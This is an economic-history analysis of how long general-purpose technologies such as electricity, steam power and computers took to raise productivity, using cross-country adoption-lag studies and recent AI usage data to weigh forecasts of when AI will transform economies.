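David and Wright were surprised that Britain resembled America as much as it did, because in the 1920s British industry was losing export markets and suffering from an overvalued pound. As in America, factories needed less capital per unit of output. This ratio had risen for decades but fell by 2.4 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, with declines in every branch of manufacturing. British productivity also grew faster after 1929 than before, as one would expect if firms had been waiting for the grid.

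They attribute much of the difference in size to workers and schools. Real labour costs in manufacturing rose by about 4.5 per cent a year in both Britain and the United States between 1913 and 1924, so high wages alone cannot explain the American surge. But American firms had long experience of paying high wages and could recruit from a growing number of high-school graduates. In Britain, apprenticeships were in decline and no new form of technical schooling had replaced them. If this is right, the gains from electricity depended on firms' experience and workers' schooling, which a country could not import along with electric motors.

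Japan's growth was steadier than America's. According to Minami's estimates, total factor productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew by 2.2 per cent a year from 1908 to 1920, by 4.3 per cent in the 1920s, and by 2.2 per cent again until 1938. American growth was only 0.2 per cent a year in 1909–19, just before the surge of the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that the war held back investment in American factories and so left more catching up for the 1920s. The American surge looks less exceptional when the poor decade before it is included. American productivity grew by an average of about 2.7 per cent a year over 1909–29, compared with about 3.1 per cent in Japan over 1908–30.

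The Japanese surge is also uncertain. Older estimates by Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky put manufacturing productivity growth lower in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright prefer Minami's figures because they allow for changes in working hours and in how intensively firms used their equipment. Those are good reasons, but a forecaster who had only the older estimates would have found no surge in that decade.

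### Separating the trend from the swings

Ristuccia and Solomou tested whether these accelerations were lasting changes or temporary booms. American manufacturing had long alternated between fast and slow growth over about twenty years. Output per worker rose by 0.7 per cent a year in the 1870s, 2.2 per cent in the 1880s, less than 0.9 per cent in the 1890s, and 1.9 per cent from 1900 to 1913. Anyone comparing the 1920s with an earlier period could mistake an upswing for a change in the trend. Where they had enough annual data, they therefore divided the record into parts:

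*logarithm of productivity = trend + long swing + business cycle + irregular movements*

They estimated the trend by two main methods. The first was a structural model, which assumes both short cycles and long swings and estimates them together with a trend that can bend over time. The second was wavelet analysis, which separates slow movements from fast ones without requiring the swings to be regular. As a check, they also used the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a common smoothing method that leaves some of the long swing in the trend.

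All three methods show the American trend speeding up between the wars, but only mildly compared with the swing in the 1920s and 1930s. The British trend sped up in the 1920s and stayed faster in the 1930s, and average growth was about twice its pre-1913 rate. The three estimates for Japan all show some acceleration but differ on its timing. Germany lacks annual figures for 1914–24, so Ristuccia and Solomou compared simple averages. The increase was too small to be statistically significant, given how much German growth fluctuated. They also had to rely on simpler comparisons for France.

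Electricity use per worker followed a similar path in Britain, France and Germany, and in Japan from a lower level. Electricity alone therefore cannot explain why productivity grew so much faster in some of these countries than in others. Ristuccia and Solomou point to economic policy and bad luck. France kept its currency tied to gold in the 1930s, and Germany suffered repeated shocks.

Electricity may well have made factories everywhere capable of more, as in the American story, with the Depression hiding the gain in France and Germany. The German test is also weak, because fourteen turbulent years are unlikely to reveal an increase of 0.7 points even if it was real. But even if the Depression explains the missing gain, that doesn't make a forecast based on the American story more reliable, because someone forecasting in 1920 could not have known which countries would suffer the worst shocks.

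Finland is a more favourable case. Edquist and Henrekson cite estimates that labour productivity growth in its business sector rose from 1.9 per cent a year in 1900–13 to 3.1 per cent in 1920–38. Electrical equipment contributed 0.4 percentage points to annual output growth in the earlier period and 1.2 in the later one.

### Did electrified industries gain more?

If electricity caused the acceleration, industries that electrified more should usually have had larger productivity gains. Ristuccia and Solomou tested this using data on 108 British manufacturing industries from 1930 to 1935. Electricity use grew faster than the workforce in 97 of them, but the correlation between growth in electricity per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

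They then asked whether electricity had made capital more productive instead. The census had no figures on capital, so for each industry they calculated the output growth left over after subtracting weighted growth in labour and electricity:

*remainder = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.1 × electricity growth*

The correlation between this remainder and growth in electricity use was 0.57. However, the remainder includes the effect of investment, and firms that bought new machines usually used more electricity too. Raising electricity's weight from 0.1 to 0.3, so that it represented all investment, reduced the correlation to 0.39.

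This is weaker support than the American data give, and the American support is itself limited. Edquist and Henrekson report that across 15 American industries, growth in motors running on factories' own electricity accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in how much productivity growth sped up in the 1920s. The British test also covers only five years. If reorganising a factory took several years, a motor bought in 1933 might have had little effect by 1935. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a quick and uniform productivity gain than against a slow one.

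Edquist's Swedish figures cover a longer period. He grouped industries by the share of their power that was electric in 1914–15. In the 1920s, output per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year in the more electrified group and 4.1 per cent in the less electrified group, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 1930s, it grew faster in the less electrified group, at 3.0 per cent a year against 2.2 per cent. Output per worker in the 1920s rose by 6.4 per cent a year in dairies, where only 12 per cent of power had been electric in 1914–15, and fell in printing, where the share had been 95 per cent.

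These results count against the expectation that early adopters would lead the surge, but they do not rule out an effect of electricity. Industries that were behind in 1914–15 had more left to electrify and may have made their gains later, and printers may have made theirs before 1920.

### The lag in each country

The usual marker for a productivity surge, electricity supplying half of factory power, would have misled a forecaster in Sweden. David had linked the American surge to that level of electrification. Sweden reached it in 1914–15, but output per worker in Swedish manufacturing fell by 2.8 per cent a year between 1913 and 1920, probably in large part because of the war. Output per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year in the 1920s, when, according to a Swedish historian whom Edquist cites, most factories adopted unit drive.

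Measuring the lag to the rise in productivity gives more consistent results. Japan's lag is about 37 years, counting from 1883 and using Minami's figures. Sweden's is 30 to 40 years, depending on the start year chosen in the 1880s. Britain's is about 43 years if the count ends in 1924, when David and Wright's later period begins, or 48 if it ends in 1929, after which growth was faster. Germany had no clear surge in productivity even after half a century. Counting from 1903, when electric drive is first known to have been used in Japanese cotton spinning, would cut Japan's lag to 17 years.

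Other countries therefore shared America's long delay between the first power stations and any large gain in factory productivity, but not its speed of adoption or its growth of 5 per cent a year. It is doubtful that Germany and France had a lasting surge at all.

The agreement on roughly forty years is also weaker evidence than it looks. Productivity growth picked up around 1920 in countries at very different stages of electrification. At that point, British factories used about as much electricity per worker as American factories had in 1907, well before the American surge. David and Wright could answer that followers need less time to benefit. But all these countries had also just been through the same war, and many had seen the same jump in real wages. The British and German comparisons skip most of the decade after 1914, so they don't show exactly when the change happened. The similar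 lags in four countries may therefore be little more than one observation of what happened after the First World War.

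## Adoption lags across many countries and technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) provides more independent observations than electricity alone. It covers 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, cars, electricity and the internet, in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention. The average is 45 years in the version published in 2010.

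### Inferring a lag from a curve

Records rarely show when a country began to use a technology in earnest. Earlier researchers mostly tracked the share of potential users who had adopted a technology. This requires detailed data on individual users, which exist for few technologies and countries. Comin and Hobijn instead used national totals, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of computers, and worked out the adoption date from how each total grew.

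Their model treats a technology as a series of improved versions. A country that has just adopted steamships gains a lot from each additional version, while a country that already uses dozens of versions gains little from one more. Use therefore grows quickly at first and then more slowly, even after allowing for the growth of the economy. If one country's curve is still steep when another's has flattened, the first country probably started later. With the quantities in logarithms, the equation is:

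*m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[0.3 ln(t − T) − 0.7(y − l)] + error*

Here m is the amount of the technology in use, y is national income, y − l is income per person, t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. The constant β₁ captures lasting differences in how much of the technology countries use, and β₂ captures the technology's general trend. The term for income per person allows for higher wages, which make the technology's output more expensive. The curve bends because of ln(t − T), which rises by 0.69 between the fifth and tenth years after adoption but by 0.10 between the fiftieth and fifty-fifth.

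Comin and Hobijn first fitted the equation to American data, which they considered the most reliable. For every other country, they kept the American values of β₂ and β₃ and fitted β₁ and T. For steam and motor ships, which they date from a 1788 American patent, the method gave adoption years of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The curve fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of the country's merchant fleet.

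These adoption dates can be later than the date of first use. Comin and Hobijn date electricity from the Pearl Street station in New York in 1882, yet their figures imply an American lag of 20 years, meaning that American electricity output grew as if the country had adopted the technology in 1902.

The method also fails quite often. Of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with more than ten years of data, only 836 gave usable results. For most of the others, the method estimated that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. Sometimes the records began only after the curve had flattened, and in some African countries civil war or decolonisation had distorted the curve.

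### How widely lags vary

The average lag is 47 years, but lags vary widely, with a median of 35 years and a standard deviation of 39. The average was 118 years for steam and motor ships, 101 for passenger railways, 57 for electricity, 46 for cars, 15 for mobile phones, 14 for personal computers and 8 for the internet. Differences between technologies account for 54 per cent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for only 18 per cent. Most of the remainder is unexplained. For a forecaster, choosing the right technology therefore matters more than choosing the right country.

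The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. The lag shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before the personal computer. As Comin and Hobijn acknowledge, it cannot continue forever. A straight line starting from the internet's eight-year lag reaches zero for technologies invented around 2002 and gives a lag of about minus seven years for the transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

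The most recent lags may also look shorter in the data than they really were. The data end in 2003, and each series needed more than ten annual observations, so a country that adopted the internet in 2000 was excluded. Almost all of the internet lags are 11 years or less, roughly the maximum this rule allows. By contrast, slow adopters of the railway had over a century to appear in the records. The trend toward shorter lags is probably real, since it also holds among the older technologies, but the averages for the newest ones are likely too low.

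A country's past lag also does not reliably predict its next one. Japan adopted steamships about 90 years later than the United States but adopted twentieth-century technologies at about the same time. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan adopted electricity ten years later than the average country but adopted technologies invented since 1950 about as quickly as other rich countries.

### Arrival and intensity of use

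A country can adopt a technology early and still use little of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates how late countries adopted a technology from how intensively they used it, covering 25 technologies in 139 countries. On a graph of use over time, later adoption moves a country's curve to the right, while less intensive use moves it down. If two countries adopted the telephone in 1900 but one always had half as many lines relative to its income, they would have the same adoption lag but different intensities of use.

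The average lag in this larger set of technologies was 42 years. Intensity in the average country was 47 per cent of the level in a group of Western countries that includes Japan. Comin and Mestieri assumed that a technology's curve bends in the same way in every country, and when they tested this assumption, they could not reject it for 94 per cent of country-technology pairs.

Over two centuries, non-Western countries narrowed the gap with the West in how soon they adopted new technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. Fitted trends put the adoption lag for a technology invented in 1820 at about 37 years in Western countries and 79 elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years. Over the same period, intensity of use outside the West fell from about 55 per cent of the Western level to 24 per cent.

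Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their trends in adoption lags and intensity of use into a model of economic growth, the trends accounted for about three quarters of that increase. Differences in lags mattered a great deal in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity drove the divergence in the twentieth. If AI reaches poor countries quickly, that would therefore be weak evidence that their incomes will catch up.

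*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, adds mobile networks, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles. It finds an average adoption lag of 41 years, and mobile networks break the pattern of widening gaps in intensity of use. After allowing for income, developing economies used 4G mobile networks 35 per cent more intensively than advanced economies. But the data include everyone within reach of a signal, even people without a phone, so they are better evidence that companies built networks in poor countries than that people there used them heavily.

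### One sample, many forecasts

The table shows how much a forecast depends on which part of Comin and Hobijn's sample a forecaster averages. It gives each technology equal weight and adds the average lag to 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. That year seems to fit their dating best, because they start from early technical steps such as the first microprocessor-based computer (1973) and the internet's communication protocol (1983). The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries, and its row excludes the United States, Britain and Japan, which Comin and Hobijn list separately.

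| Countries | All 15 technologies | Personal computers, mobile phones and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| All countries in the sample | 46 years (2063) | 12 years (2029) |
| Other OECD countries | 32 years (2049) | 10 years (2027) |
| United States | 21 years (2038) | 8 years (2025) |

The forecasts range from 2025 to 2063. Using only the three recent technologies instead of all of them makes the worldwide date 34 years earlier. It also shrinks the gap between the United States and the whole sample from 25 years to less than five. The type of average matters too, since the median lag in the full sample is 12 years shorter than the mean.

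"Recent" technologies are an ambiguous comparison class because their adoption lags vary widely. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 56 years for solar power, 37 for electric vehicles and 23 for wind power, compared with 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G. The three low-carbon technologies average 39 years, which would put AI's adoption in 2056. Digital technologies seem the better comparison for the spread of AI among users, because most people use it on phones and computers they already own. The low-carbon figures also depend heavily on the invention dates. Fink and colleagues date electric vehicles from a 1973 General Motors prototype, so the 37-year lag ends in 2010, the year their data on electric vehicles begin.

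Changing an invention date alters every country's lag by the same amount, because the adoption year comes from the shape of the curve. Comin and Hobijn's figures imply that the United States adopted the personal computer in 1981 and Latin America in 1989, on average. Counting from 1973, the lags are 8 and 16 years. Counting from 1981, when the first mass-market model went on sale, they would be zero and 8. Latin America is eight years behind in both cases. Dating AI from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would make every forecast in the table five years later without changing the gaps between rows. Ratios do depend on the start date. Latin America's lag is twice the U.S. lag counting from 1973, but the ratio is undefined counting from 1981 because the U.S. lag is zero.

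These forecasts all concern adoption, not productivity. In American factories, the productivity surge from electricity came about two decades after 1902, the adoption year the model implies.

### AI use by country

Generative AI has already spread faster than the all-technology column implies. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 70 per cent of global traffic to generative AI tools at launch, but only about 25 per cent a month later. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3 per cent in the United States, which ranked 21st. These figures are hard to reconcile with an adoption date of 2038 for the United States or 2063 for the world, even allowing for the difference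 between first use and the model's adoption year.

For AI, the larger differences between countries are now in how many people use it and how much they use it. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, usage was 27.5 per cent in the Global North (mostly richer countries) and 15.4 per cent in the Global South. In the second half of 2025, the figures were 24.7 and 14.1 per cent, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*. The gap grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points, while the ratio between the two rates hardly changed.

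The South's share rose by 1.3 points between the two reports. At that pace, it would reach the North's early 2026 level in roughly two to three and a half years, depending on whether the reports are counted as three months apart or by the midpoints of the periods they cover. In Comin and Hobijn's estimates, sub-Saharan Africa was one year behind the other OECD countries in adopting personal computers, three years behind with the internet and five with mobile phones. The AI gap looks similar in size, though a straight line through two observations is weak evidence.

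Microsoft estimates these shares from anonymised data on the use of its own products and adjusts them for each country's mix of devices and internet access. The estimates are therefore likely to be least certain where few people use Microsoft's software. The shares include anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so one question to a chatbot counts as much as daily use at work.

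Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, publishes a measure that is closer to intensity. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations and calculated for each country:

*usage index = share of global Claude use ÷ share of the working-age population*

A value of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its population. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much per person as India. Low-use countries also had a narrower range of uses. Coding made up more than half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues cite *Diffusion of New Technologies*, a 2025 paper by Kalyani, Bloom and co-authors, to support the idea that firms adopt important technologies for a few tasks first and for general purposes later. If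 countries follow the same path, India may be at an earlier stage of adoption rather than on a permanently different course.

Later editions show little sign that countries are converging. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the 20 leading countries' share of use per person had risen from 45 to 48 per cent, while the share of the ten leading states within the United States had fallen from 40 to 38 per cent. Tarre (2026), in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*, reported that Australia had taken first place by the June edition, with more than six times the use its population would predict. But Anthropic (2026) had changed its sampling and methods for that edition, so some of the movement since 2025 may come from these changes.

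Researchers disagree about how far income explains these differences. In January, Anthropic (2026) attributed much of the uneven use across countries to income per person, but *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputed that claim. Income seems to be at most part of the explanation, since the United States is richer than most of the 20 countries above it in Microsoft's ranking. Language may also matter. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

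The Anthropic index covers only one company's product, and its country figures leave out businesses that connect their own software to Claude. A country whose people prefer ChatGPT or a local model will score low however much AI it uses. The index is particularly uninformative about China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Microsoft's ranking is broader, but according to IT-Online it covers 147 economies, which leaves out dozens of countries, many of them probably small or poor.

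It is too early to apply Comin and Hobijn's method to AI. They required more than ten annual observations, and a series that began in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, would not have that many until 2033. Until then, surveys can show which countries use AI more, but not whether a country is behind because it started late or because it will use AI less intensively for a long time. For poor countries, that distinction matters more than the average lag, because a late starter can catch up within a few years, while the intensity gaps that Comin and Mestieri found lasted for decades.

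## Steam power and the disputed start of the Industrial Revolution

Steamships and passenger railways had the longest average adoption lags in Comin and Hobijn's data, each more than a century. Steam also has the longest payoff lag of the technologies that forecasters usually compare with AI. The exact length of that lag depends on which engine marks the start, because engineers kept making large improvements to steam power for more than a hundred years.

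### Three engines

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Ristuccia and Solomou point out that it had very few uses in its first half-century, mostly in mining. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the main cylinder stayed hot, and it needed only 12.5 pounds of coal for the same output. High-pressure engines followed in the first two decades of the nineteenth century and had cut the figure to 5 pounds by mid-century.

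Each improvement spread slowly. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) reports that high-pressure engines caught on first in Cornwall's tin mines, where coal was very expensive. High pressure did not pay in Lancashire's cotton mills, where coal was cheap and reliability mattered more, until the improved Lancashire boiler arrived in the early 1840s. The annual cost of a horsepower of steam to a typical Manchester mill was about £20 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

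At these prices, many manufacturers stayed with water wheels. Steam did not match water power in Britain until 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower. By 1870 steam supplied about nine times as much as water.

### How much steam added to growth

Crafts estimated steam's effect on British labour productivity with growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. For each form of steam power, the calculation has two parts:

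*contribution = (share of national income × growth in steam capital per worker) + gain from cheaper or better steam power*

In 1850–70, stationary engines (those in mines and factories) earned about 1.2 per cent of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Steam power also became cheaper, which by 1870 saved the economy about 1.2 per cent of its annual output. Spread over twenty years, that saving adds another 0.06 points a year, for a total of 0.12.

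The table gives the results for all three forms of steam power, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam therefore added almost nothing to productivity growth in the decades that most people associate with the Industrial Revolution. Even at its peak, it accounted for roughly a fifth of the growth in British output per hour, which was about 2 per cent a year in 1856–73.

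The date of the peak depends on whether railways are counted as part of steam. Comin and Hobijn treat them as a separate technology, and without them steam's contribution is higher after 1870 (0.24 points) than in 1850–70 (0.15). Steam's total contribution falls by only a quarter after 1870 if steamships are included. Crafts (2003), an earlier version of the same paper, left them out and showed a fall of almost half, from 0.38 to 0.21 points.

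Researchers also disagree about what to count. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued in 1964 that the first part of the formula should be left out, because investors who had no engines to buy would have earned a normal return elsewhere. Leaving it out halves the peak to 0.21 points but does not change its date. Crafts also omits benefits to firms that did not pay for them, such as those from larger factories and denser industrial towns. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 and possibly substantial afterwards, so including them would make steam's effect larger but no earlier.

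### The lag from each engine

The table shows the time from each engine to three end markers. The last marker is wide use across industry. Britain had not reached it by 1870, when coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacture still accounted for two thirds of the country's steam power.

| Start date | Steam equals water power (1830) | Peak contribution to growth (1850–70) | Wide industrial use (after 1870) |
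|---|---|---|---|
| 1712, Newcomen's engine | 118 years | 138–158 years | Over 158 years |
| 1769, Watt's patent | 61 years | 81–101 years | Over 101 years |
| About 1800, high-pressure engines | 30 years | 50–70 years | Over 70 years |

The longest lag is more than five times the shortest. Crafts gives two figures for the same lag, "about 80 years" after Watt in the text and about a hundred years in the abstract. Both are reasonable because they match the start and end of the peak period.

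A forecaster who treated ChatGPT's release in 2022 as the equivalent of Newcomen's engine would expect AI's largest effect on growth between 2160 and 2180. If the forecaster instead treated it as the equivalent of the first high-pressure engines, the range would be 2072 to 2092. The history of steam does not show which comparison is right, because people could tell only afterwards how much each engine would be improved.

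Wide industrial use is the least convincing end marker. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of railway, and a farmer who sent grain to market by train depended on steam without owning an engine. Steam use was widespread well before 1870 if it includes everyone who used steam-powered services, but not if it includes only engine owners.

### Was there a sharp break around 1800?

Historians once believed that productivity surged before 1830, which would make the small figures for steam in those years puzzling. In 1981 Charles Feinstein calculated growth in total factor productivity from estimates of British output that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had published in 1962. By his calculation, it rose from 0.2 per cent a year before 1800 to 1.3 per cent in 1801–30, then fell to 0.8 per cent. This fitted the idea of a "take-off", the economist Walt Rostow's term for a sudden start to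 modern growth.

Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the figures downwards in the 1980s and defended the revision in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (Crafts and Harley, 1992). They objected partly to the price index that Deane and Cole had used to convert their estimates of national income in pounds, which covered only a few years, into real output. If income rises from £100 million to £150 million while prices fall by 10 per cent, real output grows by two thirds. If the index wrongly shows prices falling by 25 per cent, output appears to double. Deane and Cole's index was unsuitable and made growth in the early nineteenth century look much too fast.

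Later researchers avoided the problem by adding up the output of each part of the economy, and found slightly slower growth still in 1801–30. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2019) combined their figures with new estimates of capital and working hours, and found that total factor productivity grew by 0.19 per cent a year in 1801–30 instead of 1.3. The famous inventions transformed only a few industries, which were too small to raise the national average quickly.

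Peter Temin objected that Britain's trade did not fit this picture of narrow progress. *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* uses a model in which countries export the goods they are relatively best at making. If only cotton and iron had improved, other British manufacturers should have lost ground abroad, but Temin contended that the export record did not show this. Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, replied with a model of the whole economy. Britain's population was growing and its farmland was limited, so it needed more imported food and had to export more of other goods to pay for it. An industry could therefore export more without becoming much more productive. This reply shows that progress could have been narrow even though exports were broad, but it does not establish that progress was narrow.

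Other evidence supports the revision more directly. *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British Industrial Revolution* estimates productivity growth from wages, rents and returns on capital instead of quantities of output. If payments to workers and owners rise faster than the prices of what they produce, they must be producing more with the same inputs. This method uses separate sources and also gives slow growth, with a modest acceleration after 1800.

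Historians now think that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than Crafts and Harley had assumed. Industry therefore gained fewer workers as its output expanded, so output per worker must have grown faster than they had estimated. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts raises his estimate of industrial labour productivity growth above those of the 1980s, though it remains below the older ones. Working hours are the weakest part of the record. In one alternative series, hours rise so much between 1760 and 1800 that output per hour would have fallen.

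None of this restores the take-off. The disagreement that remains is over how slow the acceleration was.

### Growth before steam

Growth may have begun long before 1800. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) dates the start of sustained productivity growth in England to about 1600, more than a century before Newcomen's steam engine.

National output is hard to measure that far back, so they used wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for the period. In a farming economy, more people on the same land means less output from each extra worker, and so lower wages. In their simplest version:

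*log of real wage = constant + log of productivity − 0.7 × log of population*

They estimated the 0.7 from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, they found that each 10 per cent fall in population went with a wage rise of about 7 per cent. They count any change in wages that population does not explain as a change in productivity.

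Population halved between 1300 and 1450 while wages rose, then recovered while wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. During the seventeenth century, population grew without the fall in wages that had accompanied earlier growth, so productivity must have been rising. If population grows by 20 per cent and wages stay the same, for example, the equation implies that productivity rose by about 14 per cent.

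The year 1600 is only the most likely date. The simple version gives a 60 per cent chance that the change came before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it came before 1680. But the year hardly matters for the history of steam, since even 1680 was a generation before Newcomen's engine.

Every version of the paper dates the start of productivity growth to 1600, but the estimated growth rates have changed. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) reported that the 2021 version had productivity growing by 4 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1810. The 2023 version had 3 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1760 and 6 per cent from 1770. A 2024 revision and the article published in 2025 lowered the early rate to 2 per cent, and the 2024 revision gives 5 per cent for 1810 to 1860.

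The speed-up after 1800 depends heavily on how the model treats land. If land stays as important to production as it was in 1700, productivity grows by 16 per cent a decade in the early nineteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues prefer to let its importance fall, because coal was replacing firewood and the muscle power of people and animals, which needed land to grow fuel or food. This lowers the rate to 5 per cent. They also fixed the year of the speed-up at 1810 in advance, so the date is not independent evidence of a break.

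Bouscasse and colleagues assume that employers paid workers the value of what an extra worker produced, which is doubtful for a society that was only slowly leaving serfdom behind. If employers gradually lost the power to hold wages down, the model would count part of the resulting wage rise as productivity growth. The researchers think this bias is small because the process was slow. The main version of their model also assumes that the number of days people worked per year stayed constant. Using estimates that working days increased raises productivity growth to 3 per cent a decade after 1600 and 6 per cent after 1810, but does not change the date when growth began.

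Other scholars using different data reach different dates. Stephen Broadberry and co-authors find slow, steady growth in income per person from 1270. Gregory Clark's series, which combines wages, rents and returns on capital, shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it almost doubled between 1500 and 1850. Clark's result seems the hardest to believe, since Robert Allen found that productivity in English farming alone rose by 162 per cent over the same period, and Clark himself called the swings in the series inexplicable if they were real.

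### What "as large as the Industrial Revolution" means

If England's economy was already growing before anyone had a useful steam engine, steam is a poor measure of how long a technology takes to transform an economy. If we count from Watt's patent to the prosperity of the 1860s, we would then attribute to steam changes that had other causes. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest several from around 1600 or earlier, including printing, expanding trade and the break-up of monastic estates.

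One could object that their treatment of land indirectly gives steam a large role. The fall from 16 to 5 per cent a decade means that they attribute most of the apparent productivity growth after 1810 to the declining importance of land, and they name the coal-fired steam engine as the main reason for that decline. This objection is fair for the nineteenth century, but coal use did not depend on steam engines. Their own energy figures show that coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, when people burned it for heat and Newcomen had not yet built an engine. Crafts's figures also make a large effect of steam engines before 1830 unlikely.

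The slower growth estimates also affect the definition of transformative AI, which takes the Industrial Revolution as its standard of comparison. Productivity would double in 54 years at Feinstein's old rate for 1801–30, but in about 140 years at Bouscasse and colleagues' rate of 5 per cent a decade. American total factor productivity grew by 0.59 per cent a year in 1974–90, three times the rate that Crafts now gives for Britain in 1801–30, yet economists at the time were complaining that computers had done nothing for productivity.

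If "as large as the Industrial Revolution" refers to the yearly pace of change, a technology could qualify without anyone noticing much. The Industrial Revolution was large because of the change that accumulated. Energy use in England and Wales rose more than tenfold between 1700 and 1850. A change of that total size within twenty years would be far faster than the Industrial Revolution. Doubling productivity in twenty years would take growth of about 3.5 per cent a year. Two forecasters can therefore agree that AI will match the Industrial Revolution and still expect very different growth rates.

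### Do lags shorten with each new technology?

Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, writes that computing brought gains with unprecedented speed compared with steam, and that society has become better at exploiting new technologies. If so, AI should raise productivity sooner than earlier technologies did. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, likewise finds that the gains from steam and electricity came after a substantial lag, but does not say the same of computing.

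The pattern is easy to produce by counting from Watt in 1769, the first power stations in 1881 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971, but these dates mark different stages of development. The table uses three more consistent rules for choosing start dates. For steam, the count ends in 1860, the middle of its peak period. For electricity and computers, it ends in 1921 and 1997, as in earlier calculations.

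| Start of the count | Steam | Electricity | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous early version (1769, 1881, 1952) | 91 years | 40 years | 45 years |
| About 1 per cent of capital or power (1820, 1894, 1971) | 40 years | 27 years | 26 years |
| Version that suited many ordinary users (1842, 1895, 1981) | 18 years | 26 years | 16 years |

The 1820 date is a rough estimate. Stationary engines made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital stock in 1830, and their numbers had been growing quickly. Jovanovic and Rousseau's rule refers to the median industry, which steam would have reached later, so applying the rule strictly would shorten steam's lag. The last row uses the Lancashire boiler, alternating current from Niagara Falls and the IBM PC as starting points.

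Lags shorten at both steps only in the middle row, where the second reduction is just one year. In the first row, computers took longer than electricity, and in the last row, electricity took longer than steam. The last row's result also depends on choosing the boiler as steam's starting point. Railways produced most of steam's peak contribution and could begin without that boiler. Counting from 1830, when the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, makes steam's lag 30 years and restores the pattern of shortening lags.

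The steam figures are also British, while the others are American. In the United States, steam did not overtake water power until the 1860s, about thirty years later than in Britain. Using American figures throughout would probably make steam's lag longer and the improvement since then larger.

The comparison holds up better if it measures how long each technology took to match steam's peak contribution to growth, 0.41 percentage points a year, rather than how long each took to reach its own peak. Computing and communications equipment added an average of 0.68 points a year to American labour productivity growth in 1974–90, so it had passed steam's peak by 1990 at the latest. That gives a lag of at most 38 years from 1952, 19 from 1971 or 9 from 1981, each well below steam's figure in the same row. Part of the gap between the 0.68 and 0.41 points comes from how American statisticians adjust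 computer prices for quality. On Crafts's estimates, removing that adjustment would lower the computing figure by a little under 0.2 points, which would still leave it above steam's.

Computers thus produced benefits faster than steam under every set of dates tried here. A forecaster who expects AI to be faster than computers on this basis must assume that each technology produces benefits faster than the one before. Three cases are weak evidence for that trend, because three lags drawn at random would fall in descending order one time in six.

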